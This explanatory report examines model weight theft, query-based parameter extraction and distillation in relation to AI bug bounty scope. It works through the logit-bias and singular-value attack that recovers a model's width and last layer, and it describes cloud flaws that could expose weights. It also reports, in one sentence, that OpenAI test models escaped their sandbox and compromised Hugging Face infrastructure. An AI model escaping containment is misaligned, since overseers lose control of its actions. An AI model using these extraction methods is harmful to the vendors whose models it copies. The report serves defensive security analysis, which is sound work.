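# Model Weight Theft, Query-Based Extraction and Distillation in AI Bug Bounty Scope

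## What can be taken from a model that is only reachable through an API?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, and on its weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access to the models through an API (application programming interface). A customer's software sends text to the API, and the vendor's computers run the model and send text back. The customer pays for each token, a word or part of a word, that the model reads or writes.

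The secrecy extends to the design. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI, citing competition and safety, left even the model's size out of its technical report on GPT-4. Models are expensive to train, and knowing more about a model makes it easier to attack.

An intruder may copy the model's files, but a customer with an ordinary account can also sometimes compute a few of the weights, extract text that the vendor meant to hide, or collect enough answers to train an imitation. Vendors usually handle reports of leaking weights through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They usually treat training a rival model on the answers as a violation of the terms of service and ban the customer.

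### One request, from tokens to text

Suppose a vendor sells a model called Heron, which is fictional but has realistic dimensions. It has 70 billion weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the vocabulary size that Carlini and colleagues give for GPT-4. A customer sends it the words "The capital of Norway is".

Software on the vendor's servers splits the sentence into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The numbers pass through a stack of layers, which contains nearly all of the 70 billion weights. The stack outputs a list of 8,192 numbers, the hidden vector, which encodes what the model has computed about the text so far. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. Carlini and colleagues write this whole stage as g(p), where p is the prompt.

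One layer remains. It is a matrix, W, with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each entry in the hidden vector. Multiplying the two gives 100,000 logits, a raw score for every token that could come next. A function called softmax then turns scores into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(W · g(p))

Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If "Oslo" has a logit of 12, "a" has 9, "Bergen" has 7, and the rest are low enough to ignore, the probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. The vendor's software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

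Most of this stays with the vendor. How much the customer sees depends on the API, and OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, is a fair guide to the usual options. The customer gets the text and can also request logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. They can set a temperature, which makes token sampling more or less random, and a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the software adds to the logit of any token the customer chooses. Not every model supports every option, and the newer reasoning models differ most.

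In the Norway example, the logprobs are −0.055, −3.055 and −5.055. The second and third are 3 and 5 below the first, and the logits differ by the same amounts, so a customer who sees logprobs knows the logits except for one shared constant. A bias of 5 on "Bergen" would make its score equal to that of "Oslo", and a larger bias can bring an obscure token into the visible 20. Carlini and colleagues combined logprobs and logit bias to rebuild full sets of logits and, from those, the matrix W, before OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make this harder.

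Many current models also write a reasoning trace, intermediate text in which they work through the task before answering. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says that a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The API reports how many there were but does not show them, and OpenAI bills customers for them as output. Google normally gives users a summary of the trace, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

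### What the taker ends up holding

The weight files are the worst thing to lose, but no API request returns them. A thief has to get into the systems that store or run the model, or already work there. At two bytes per number, Heron's weights come to about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Anyone who has the files and knows the architecture can run Heron on their own machines, where the vendor can't close their account or read their logs. They can also train it further until it no longer refuses anything. MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the commercial damage as unlimited use of the service without paying its owner.

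Parameter extraction, which means computing some of the weights or architecture details such as the width from the model's answers to queries, yields far less. Heron's last layer holds 100,000 × 8,192 numbers, about 819 million, or a little over 1% of the model. A customer who recovered all of them still could not generate text, because they would lack everything that turns a prompt into a hidden vector. They would know that Heron is 8,192 wide. Width often tracks total size, as Carlini and colleagues note, so a competitor could make a decent guess at Heron's size, and a future attacker would start out knowing slightly more about the model. The same group took the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions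 of parameters.

One reason to extract even 1% of a model is reconnaissance. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes that extracting a model's internals is often a step towards further attacks, because an attacker who knows the weights and architecture can mount stronger attacks than an outsider could.

A stolen reasoning trace is text and contains no weights. If Heron is asked to find the flaw in a contract, it might write 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 300-token answer, and someone who steals the trace has the reasoning as well as the answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, gives two reasons to guard the trace: it can reveal information withheld from the final answer, and it can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. The operators in that case obtained the reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with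 the model, without breaking encryption or getting into a database.

A single reasoning trace is of little use, but a hundred thousand can serve as a training set. For this reason, the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls traces a prime target. There is some evidence that the exact wording matters. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks in which models trained on exact traces outperformed models trained on high-level summaries. This gives vendors a good reason to publish only summaries. O’Shei still dislikes withholding the traces, arguing that customers pay for those tokens and need them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

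The last thing that can be taken is the model's capability, which doesn't require access to Heron's internals. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a competitor sends Heron half a million questions about contract law, stores the answers, and trains its own 8-billion-weight model, Wren, on the pairs. Wren has its own architecture, and none of its weights are copied from Heron. It may come close to Heron on contract law but be hopeless at organic chemistry. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. According to the Frontier Model Forum, how good the student gets depends partly on how many outputs its makers can collect and how much computing power they have for training.

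Wren's makers save time and money. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), distillation costs a fraction of what independent development does, and the student is unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards. But Anthropic also calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. If Heron's vendor had used the same procedure to train Wren, nobody would object, since the only difference would be that the vendor had permission.

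### Paying a finder, punishing a user

Suppose a researcher notices that a malformed request makes Heron's API return all 100,000 logits. She checks the scope of the vendor's bug bounty, the rules on which systems and kinds of finding it accepts, and files a report with a demonstration. Engineers triage the report by trying to reproduce the behaviour and deciding whether it is a real flaw and whether they already knew about it. They then rate its severity, which determines the reward. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a version from March 2025 whose AI provisions Google has since changed, set the reward by a grid of impact against probability. Rewards range from a mention in a hall of fame to $13,337, and a panel makes the final decision. Issues that Google already knows about earn nothing. Duplicate reports commonly earn nothing either, so if two people report the same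 flaw, only the first is paid. Many vendors add a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over research that stays within the rules.

Terms of service are a contract that the customer accepts on opening an account, and they apply whether or not anyone finds or reports a flaw. A customer can breach them by putting ordinary requests to a forbidden use. According to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), an article in a German AI publication, Anthropic's customers may not train an AI model on its outputs without prior permission, nor use its services to build a competing product. A vendor that suspects a breach can suspend the account or go to court, but it has to infer the purpose from the traffic, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that every querying method it lists also has benign uses. KIberblick recounts an anonymous complaint from a company that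 said it trained no models and had been given 24 hours to prove to Anthropic that it was not distilling Claude. The poster suspected that automated regression tests had prompted the accusation. The story is uncorroborated, since the poster never published Anthropic's message and Anthropic had made no public comment by 26 November 2026. It does illustrate that the burden of proof can fall on the accused customer, whereas in a bug bounty it falls on the person reporting the flaw.

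### Two meanings of "model extraction"

The phrase "model extraction" in a vendor's rules is ambiguous, because careful writers use it both for computing a model's weights and for training a copy on its answers.

The term "extraction" has been ambiguous since the earliest research. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) used it both for solving equations to obtain a simple model's parameters and for training a new model on the answers when the API returned only labels. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks what an attacker might want. At the top is an exact copy, followed by a model that gives the same output for every possible input, then one that agrees with the original on a chosen range of inputs, mistakes included, and finally one that does the job as well. For many networks, an exact copy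 is impossible to obtain through queries. In a common type of network, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out leaves the outputs unchanged, so no number of queries could tell the two versions apart. The ranking is useful, but "extraction" still covers everything on it, from recovered weights down to a student like Wren.

Later work still does not agree on what these terms mean. Carlini and colleagues describe "model stealing" on one page as extracting weights and on the next as recovering functionality. Zhao and colleagues use "model extraction" even more broadly, to include recovering training data and stealing prompts. *JudgeStealer* (2026) separates "functionality extraction" from "parameter/architecture extraction", which is the distinction that matters for bounties.

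Official definitions differ too. NIST uses "model extraction" to mean learning about a model's architecture and parameters through queries. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* instead describes collecting a model's outputs and training a separate model to mimic it. MITRE files that technique under *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, although no file leaves the vendor's systems. Google's threat analysts treat "model extraction attacks" and "distillation attacks" as the same thing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) also describes campaigns to "extract the capabilities" of a model.

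NIST describes extraction as an attack on things the provider wants to keep confidential, while Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that extraction does not threaten the confidentiality of AI services. Both statements are reasonable despite the apparent contradiction, because NIST is referring to hidden parameters and Google is referring to copied behaviour and the risk to ordinary users. A researcher who applied Google's statement to parameters would draw the wrong conclusion about what is worth reporting.

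From here on, "weight exfiltration" means copying the stored files out of the systems that hold them, "parameter extraction" means computing weights or architecture details from a model's answers, and "distillation" means training on a model's outputs, with or without permission. By these definitions, the customer who works out that Heron is 8,192 wide has performed parameter extraction, and the makers of Wren have distilled Heron.

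## How could the weight files themselves be stolen, and which routes can a bounty reach?

A thief could look for a copy of Heron's weight files in several places. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists five environments in which developers have to protect a model. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 security and AI experts for the study.

### Where the copies are

While Heron is training, the training software regularly saves a copy of its weights so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Once training ends, researchers load the finished model to test it or train it further. Employees use it in their own work, and the servers behind the public API run it for customers. The vendor may also let another organisation run Heron on that organisation's machines, which puts a copy outside the vendor's direct control.

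Encrypting the weight files gives only limited protection. A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the server can usually copy them. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a processor is working on it, would make this much harder. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

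Large weight files help the defender because they take longer to copy. Heron's 140 gigabytes are modest, and RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes. If the vendor capped traffic leaving its weight servers at one megabyte per second, copying Heron would take 39 hours and copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days. That cap would still leave room for about 250,000 tokens of English text per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and little burden to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. No cap would stop the theft of architecture details, which are so small that an engineer can memorize them.

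Cloud platforms add more copies of the weights. *ModeLeak*, a 2024 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. Fine-tuning a model there creates an entry in a model registry. Deploying the model creates further copies in a separate project that Google manages, some in storage buckets (online folders) and some in container images (software packaged to run anywhere). For a fine-tuned large language model, the buckets also hold an adapter, a file of extra weights that modifies the base model.

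### Thirty-eight routes in nine classes

RAND counts 38 "attack vectors", or techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and says attackers have used the vast majority of them in the real world. RAND did not ask which of them a bug bounty could uncover, but for most of the nine classes it groups them into, it is fairly clear whether a bounty could.

| RAND's class | Routes | Examples | Could an outsider find and report it? |
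|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Outdated software, previously unknown flaws | Yes |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Exposed keys, deceiving staff | Exposed keys, yes; deceiving staff, usually no |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws in login or encryption software, deliberate backdoors | Mostly yes |
| Bypassing security altogether | 3 | Misconfigured storage, poorly protected extra copies | Yes, if visible from outside |
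| AI-specific routes | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, prompts that trigger code | Software flaws, yes |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals leaking from equipment | Rarely |
| Physical access | 7 | Burglary, planted devices, armed break-in | No |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised code, equipment or contractors | Flaws in code, yes; dishonest suppliers, no |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, a planted employee | No |

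The AI-specific class also contains parameter extraction and distillation, because RAND's subject includes mimicry of a model as well as theft.

By a rough count, a bounty hunter could find and report about fifteen of the 38. Suppose a researcher notices that one of the Heron vendor's storage buckets is open to anyone on the internet. This is an ordinary security bug, of a kind that companies were paying for long before large language models existed. The vendor's engineers can open the same link, see the same files and close the bucket. The report would be valid even if the bucket held only old server logs, although a copy of Heron would presumably raise the severity. Similarly, a researcher who finds a flaw that lets an outsider run code on a server doesn't have to show that the server holds weights, because control of the server is bad enough.

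Bribery doesn't fit this procedure. To demonstrate that one of the vendor's engineers would sell the weights for $500,000, the researcher would have to offer someone $500,000, and the vendor would have no faulty software to patch afterwards. An engineer who copies files she has permission to read isn't exploiting a bug either. RAND recommends that organisations cut the number of people with that permission and make them work through software that doesn't let them copy the weights. Some of its experts said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

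This is a serious gap in what bounties cover, since the experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The gap is wider still for knowledge about how a model works, because a person may be able to pass on a valuable idea in a few sentences but can't memorize 70 billion weights. In 2026, RAND extended its framework to the techniques and design know-how behind AI models, which overlap with architecture details. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists 44 routes to such knowledge, including former employees, people reading over a researcher's shoulder and friendly conversations that draw out secrets. Experts at the study's workshop consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as the top threat.

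Bounties can still help with some of the routes in the same study. Those that experts considered feasible even for the weakest attackers include exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and compromised software components. Outsiders can often spot these, so companies have good reason to pay to learn about them before attackers do.

### Which attackers a bounty helps to stop

RAND also sorts defences into five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions with each attacker's resources. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. Level 2 should stop a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000, and level 3 should stop an insider or ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. The attackers at levels 4 and 5 are mostly states. Level 4 should stop a hundred specialists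 with a year and up to $10 million, and level 5 should stop a thousand with years and up to $1 billion. The 2026 study keeps this scale for weights but renames the levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel scale for know-how.

RAND introduces bug bounties at level 2, which makes sense because many bounty hunters are themselves skilled individuals with a few weeks to spare. Level 2 does not cover insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At level 3, RAND adds penetration tests of the buildings and a well-funded outside red team, which the company hires to attack it. The red team sees the design and the code and tests what an insider could do. At level 4, testers try to get the weights out, both manually and with automated tools. The company can authorise all these tests by contract with people it has chosen, but opening them to the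 public would be reckless.

RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. Developers have set lower targets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, under which the company aims to be highly protected against most attempts to steal weights. The attackers in scope include criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic leaves theft by state-level adversaries to a higher standard, so its ASL-3 aims are close to RAND's level 3. A bounty can test the defences against outside hackers much better than those against employees.

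### Flaws that could have led to model theft

Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers published several flaws in the software and platforms that run AI models, and listed model theft or exposure among the consequences. Three cases involve quite different kinds of access.

Triton is NVIDIA's open-source software for running models on a server. The cloud security company Wiz found that an outsider could take over a Triton server without logging in. According to Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, an error message included the name of a private area of the server's memory, and Triton accepted that name from a user without checking whether the area was theirs. The attacker could then read and change that memory and go on to run their own code.

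Wiz lists model theft first among the possible consequences, which is reasonable because a server running a model must have access to its weights. It reports no actual theft. Wiz told NVIDIA about the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published a patch on 4 August. Wiz doesn't mention a reward. It calls the chain critical, but according to SecurityWeek, two of the three flaws are rated high and the other medium. A researcher who had found only the medium flaw would have had a much weaker report, even though that flaw was a step towards the weights.

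Hacking contests also pay for such flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes another Triton bug, reported through Pwn2Own, a contest that pays for working attacks. An attacker needed no login and could combine the bug with others to run code with full control of the machine. NVIDIA has fixed this bug too.

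The researchers who studied Vertex AI obtained weights, but only in their own test environments. In the 2024 case, Unit 42 deployed a rigged model in a test project and found that the account running it could read every other model deployed there. Google had greyed out the export button for fine-tuned language models, but the researchers copied the adapters from the storage buckets. They describe taking fine-tuned models and adapters, which belong to customers, but not the base model that Google supplies. A real attacker would have had to persuade someone at the victim company to deploy the rigged model, perhaps by leaving it in a public repository. Google fixed the problem, and Unit 42 mentions no reward.

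Two years later, the same team found an attack that did not require the victim to choose a malicious model. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in the software that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI. If a customer didn't specify a storage bucket, the software picked one with a predictable name and did not check who owned it. An attacker could create that bucket in advance, so the customer's model was uploaded to the attacker's account. The attacker then had about two and a half seconds to replace it with a malicious file before Google's systems read it. When the customer deployed the model, the malicious file ran inside Google's infrastructure and sent the attacker a credential. The attack worked only on customers who had not already used the default bucket in that region.

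With that credential, the researchers read files from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including a complete model with its trained weights. They call this "cross-deployment model theft". The attacker would already have had the victim's own upload before any code ran. Unit 42 reported the flaw through Google's Vulnerability Reward Program on 5 March 2026. Google gave it top severity within five days and completed the fix on 15 April. Unit 42 does not say whether Google paid a bounty, but the programme accepted a route to weights as a conventional cloud security bug, caused by a guessable name and a missing ownership check.

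Replicate, a company that hosts other people's models, failed to isolate its customers from one another. Customers could upload models packaged with their own code, so Wiz uploaded a malicious one and used it to run commands on Replicate's infrastructure. Wiz then reached a queue that held requests from many customers. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that an attacker could have read and altered other customers' prompts and results, and sent questions to their private models. This would have given the attacker roughly the access an ordinary API customer has, rather than the weight files, but to models whose owners had never offered access to the public.

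Wiz demonstrated the attack on a second account of its own and told Replicate in January 2024. Replicate fixed the flaw promptly. Wiz says that no customer data was compromised and mentions no reward. The Hacker News (2024) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, and adds that Wiz had recently described similar problems at Hugging Face, a much larger model host, which could have exposed other customers' models. In July 2026, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

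None of these reports involved a researcher taking the weights of a leading proprietary model from its developer. 0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI, classes the disclosure of weights as severe, and its *Weights and Layers Disclosure* gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who retrieves a model's weights through a flaw in the systems that serve it. No vendor or researcher seems to have published a case in which a bounty went to somebody who had taken a frontier model's weights.

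The weights may still be vulnerable. A sensible researcher who gains access to a weight server will stop and report it, because downloading the files adds legal risk and proves little more. The vendor may then fix the flaw without disclosing it. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing news coverage of Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

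## How much of a model's internals can be computed from its API answers?

An API customer without access to the weight files can still compute some of a model's internals from its answers. No published attack of this kind has recovered a whole large language model. The most anyone has reported extracting from a commercial model is its last layer, in 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues. OpenAI and Google have since restricted the API options that the attack relied on, so it no longer works. The mathematics behind it still applies to nearly every language model, and most later work builds on it.

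### Counting a model's dimensions

The attack works because the last layer turns a short list of numbers into a long one without adding independent information. In Heron, it turns a hidden vector with 8,192 entries into 100,000 logits.

A toy model with a hidden vector of two numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens makes this easier to see. Suppose the rows of its secret matrix W are (2, 1) for "Oslo", (1, 0) for "a", (1, 1) for "Bergen", (0, 1) for "the" and (1, −1) for "cold". To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the row by the matching number in the hidden vector and adds the results. If a prompt produces the hidden vector (1, 1), "Oslo" gets 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. An attacker sends three prompts, whose hidden vectors happen to be (1, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 1), and sees only the logits:

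| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Bergen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| the | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| cold | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The third column is five times the first minus twice the second. For "Oslo", 5 × 3 − 2 × 4 = 7, and the same rule works for the other four tokens. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden vector has two entries without seeing it.

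Nobody could spot such mixtures by eye in a real model, so Carlini and colleagues stack the lists of logits into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition. This standard procedure splits a matrix into independent directions and assigns each a size, called its singular value. The toy table has singular values of about 10.9, 2.46 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the width is 2.

In practice, rounding errors keep the leftover values slightly above zero, so the researchers look for the steepest drop. They also need more prompts than the model has dimensions, because with fewer no drop appears. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 2,048 dimensions, the drop came at 2,047. Their estimates were right or off by one for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they got 757 because the model has 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757.

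The same table reveals most of W. Its first two columns are W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix made up of the first two hidden vectors. The attacker gets (3, 4) for "Oslo" instead of the true row, (2, 1), and the same matrix distorts every other row. For a real model of width h, the decomposition gives a more accurate version of this product, W · G, where G is an unknown, invertible h × h matrix. The attacker can't determine G from the logits, because a model with W · G as its last layer would give identical answers if its earlier layers produced correspondingly altered hidden vectors. The researchers prove that nobody can extract W exactly from a standard transformer.

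### Reading logits that the API hides

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned complete lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to up to 300 tokens. Combining these two features was enough to reconstruct the complete list.

Suppose that after "The capital of Norway is", the token "fjord" has a logit of −6, which is 18 below "Oslo" and too low for the API to return its logprob. The attacker adds a bias of 20, raising the logit to 14, and the API returns logprobs of about −0.134 for "fjord" and −2.134 for "Oslo". "Fjord" is now 2 above "Oslo", so subtracting the bias of 20 puts it 18 below. The attacker repeats this with four tokens per query, keeping "Oslo" among the returned tokens as a reference. After about 25,000 queries, they know every token's logit relative to "Oslo". They still don't know the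 constant shared by all the logits, so they set the logit of "Oslo" to zero.

That covers one prompt, and Heron would need more than 8,192 of them, so recovering its last layer this way would take over 200 million queries. Finding only the width would take roughly 17 million, because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more tokens than there are dimensions. The researchers reduced the number of queries further by using the bias to make a model repeat one token, which let them read logits at several positions in a single response.

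Hiding the logprobs slows the attack but doesn't stop it. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a way to find the gap between two tokens' logits from the chosen token alone. The attacker sets the temperature to zero, so that the API always returns the top token, and uses binary search to find the smallest bias that makes "fjord" replace "Oslo", which equals the gap. By searching for many tokens in parallel, Carlini and colleagues reduced this to 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query per logit when the API returned five logprobs.

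### What the 2024 attack recovered

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to test five models and confirmed that they had found the right width for each.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
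| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the last layer only from Ada and Babbage, and the "under $20" in the paper's abstract refers to those two models. For the other three models, they estimated the cost but did not extract the weights. The abstract's figure of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo is the estimate for the cheaper of the two versions.

The recovered weights were close to the real ones. After the researchers found the G that best aligned the two matrices, the root-mean-square error was 5 × 10⁻⁴ for Ada and 7 × 10⁻⁴ for Babbage. The paper's introduction describes the same results less precisely, as a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴. For comparison, randomly initialised weights were off by about 2 × 10⁻² in their tests on open models. Aligning the matrices requires the true weights, so a real attacker could not have done this check or removed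 G.

OpenAI's GPT-3 models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so Ada's last layer holds about 51 million numbers and Babbage's about 103 million. G leaves about 1 million of Ada's and 4 million of Babbage's undetermined. Pythia-1.4B is as wide as Babbage and has 1.4 billion weights. If Babbage has similar proportions, the researchers recovered about 7% of its weights and none of the earlier layers, which do nearly all the computation. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer.

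### An estimate made without OpenAI's help

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $1,000. Their experience is probably closer to what an ordinary attacker would have faced.

Their main difficulty was that OpenAI's API gave slightly different logprobs when they repeated a request. They guessed that several copies of the model were running on different hardware, each with its own small rounding errors. Mixing answers from different copies would have made the calculation inaccurate. To tell the copies apart, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every request and compared the gap between their logprobs. This left room for only three new tokens per query, and they had to repeat queries until one copy had supplied a full set of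 answers.

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 full outputs in February 2024. The singular values dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which suggested an odd width for a language model, since designers usually choose powers of two or sums of them. The researchers considered 4,608 but thought 4,096 more likely, because faulty outputs look like extra dimensions. If about 500 outputs were corrupt, a model 4,096 wide would appear to be about 4,600 wide.

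They inferred from the width of 4,096 that GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 7 billion weights, like most known models of that width. This inference is much weaker than the one for the width, and they acknowledge that it fails for mixture-of-experts models, which hold many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few for each token. OpenAI asked Carlini's group not to publish the width it had confirmed, so outsiders can't check the 4,096 figure.

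The team also found harmless uses for the method, which is partly why they thought vendors might reasonably choose not to block it. Almost any change to a model's last layer changes the set of outputs the model can produce, so a customer who has mapped that set can tell whether a vendor has quietly replaced the model or only changed the hidden instructions before each prompt.

### Numerical precision from one request

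Architecture details also include the format a model's computers use to store numbers. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identify this format from a single API call without using logit bias.

BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, can represent only certain values. Between 8 and 16 they are 1/16 apart, so a logit can be 12 or 12.0625 but nothing in between. Turning logits into logprobs subtracts the same amount from all of them, which moves them off these values. The researchers try adding back different amounts to see whether all the results are values BF16 can represent. In the Norway example, the logprobs were −0.055, −3.055 and −5.055. Adding 12.055 gives 12, 9 and 7, which all fit. Adding 12.1 gives 12.045, 9.045 and 7.045, none of which fit. Three numbers might all fit by luck, but twenty are very unlikely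 to. If no amount works for BF16, the model must have used a different format, such as the much finer 32-bit FP32.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to find that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32 logits, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. A vendor can store a model's weights in one format and compute its logits in another, so this doesn't establish how much space the weights take up. The leak is small, but it requires only ordinary logprobs, so restrictions on combining them with a bias would not prevent it.

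### Why small networks can be copied exactly

Researchers can recover every layer of some neural networks. Most of this work concerns networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

Suppose a network with one input and one neuron computes 3 × ReLU(2x − 4) + 1. Its output stays at 1 until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 each time x rises by 1. An attacker who can choose x freely and read the output precisely can find the bend at 2 and the slope of 6, and then predict the output for every x. The attacker can't tell whether the 6 came from 2 × 3 or 1 × 6, because 6 × ReLU(x − 2) + 1 gives the same outputs.

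Each neuron in a larger network has its own boundary where it switches on. The attacker varies the input until the slope changes, then measures how much it changes in each direction. Those changes are proportional to the neuron's incoming weights. The attacker still has to work out which side of the boundary the neuron is active on, a step called sign recovery. Once they have recovered a whole layer, they can account for its effects and start on the next.

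Recent attacks need less information. In the "hard-label" setting, an image classifier returns only its chosen label, such as "cat", with no scores. Cryptographers showed at Eurocrypt 2025 that extraction was still possible in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate as networks get larger. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) argues that it isn't always. Some neurons are almost always switched on, and the attack can't continue correctly until it has recovered their weights. To do that, it must find inputs that switch them off, which gets exponentially harder in deeper networks. The paper proposes a workaround that operates across layers.

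Other researchers have improved individual steps. *Normal Alignment* (2026) describes exact sign recovery in polynomial time. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need for the attacker to know the network's layout in advance. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports speeding up extraction by several orders of magnitude, in experiments that included LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network from the 1990s. LeNet-5 has roughly 60,000 weights, less than a millionth as many as Heron.

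Carlini and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the ReLU attacks, list several obstacles besides size. An attacker can change a numerical input from 2 to 2.001 and look for a bend in the output, but a token such as "Norway" can't be changed by a small amount. Large language models mostly use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so they don't have sharp bends. They also contain components that the ReLU attacks can't handle, including attention, which lets the model combine information from different parts of a text. Their APIs also return numbers with limited precision.

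The last-layer attack avoids these problems because only a matrix multiplication separates the hidden vector from the logits. An attack one layer deeper would have to undo a nonlinear step, where the argument about mixtures of columns no longer holds. Carlini and colleagues wrote that their attack could "probably not" be extended to a whole model, at least not directly.

Smooth functions now look like less of an obstacle to extracting a model's weights. They have no sharp bends, but they do curve, and the way a block's output curves depends on the weights inside it. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) used this curvature to attack feed-forward blocks, which hold a large share of a transformer's weights, in small image-recognition models. With 8,193 queries to a block, they recovered the directions of its first layer's weights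 with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. When they put a rebuilt block into the original model, the model gave the same classification as before over 92% of the time.

To do this, an attacker has to feed chosen numbers directly into one block, read the raw numbers that come out, and already know the architecture. Heron's API allows none of that. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that such access could arise where different machines run different parts of a model. Work on attention is at an earlier stage. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses a simplified version of attention and reports no immediate implications for real systems.

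### Getting more out of the last layer

Since 2024, researchers have also tried to learn more about the last layer itself, or to attack it with less help from the API.

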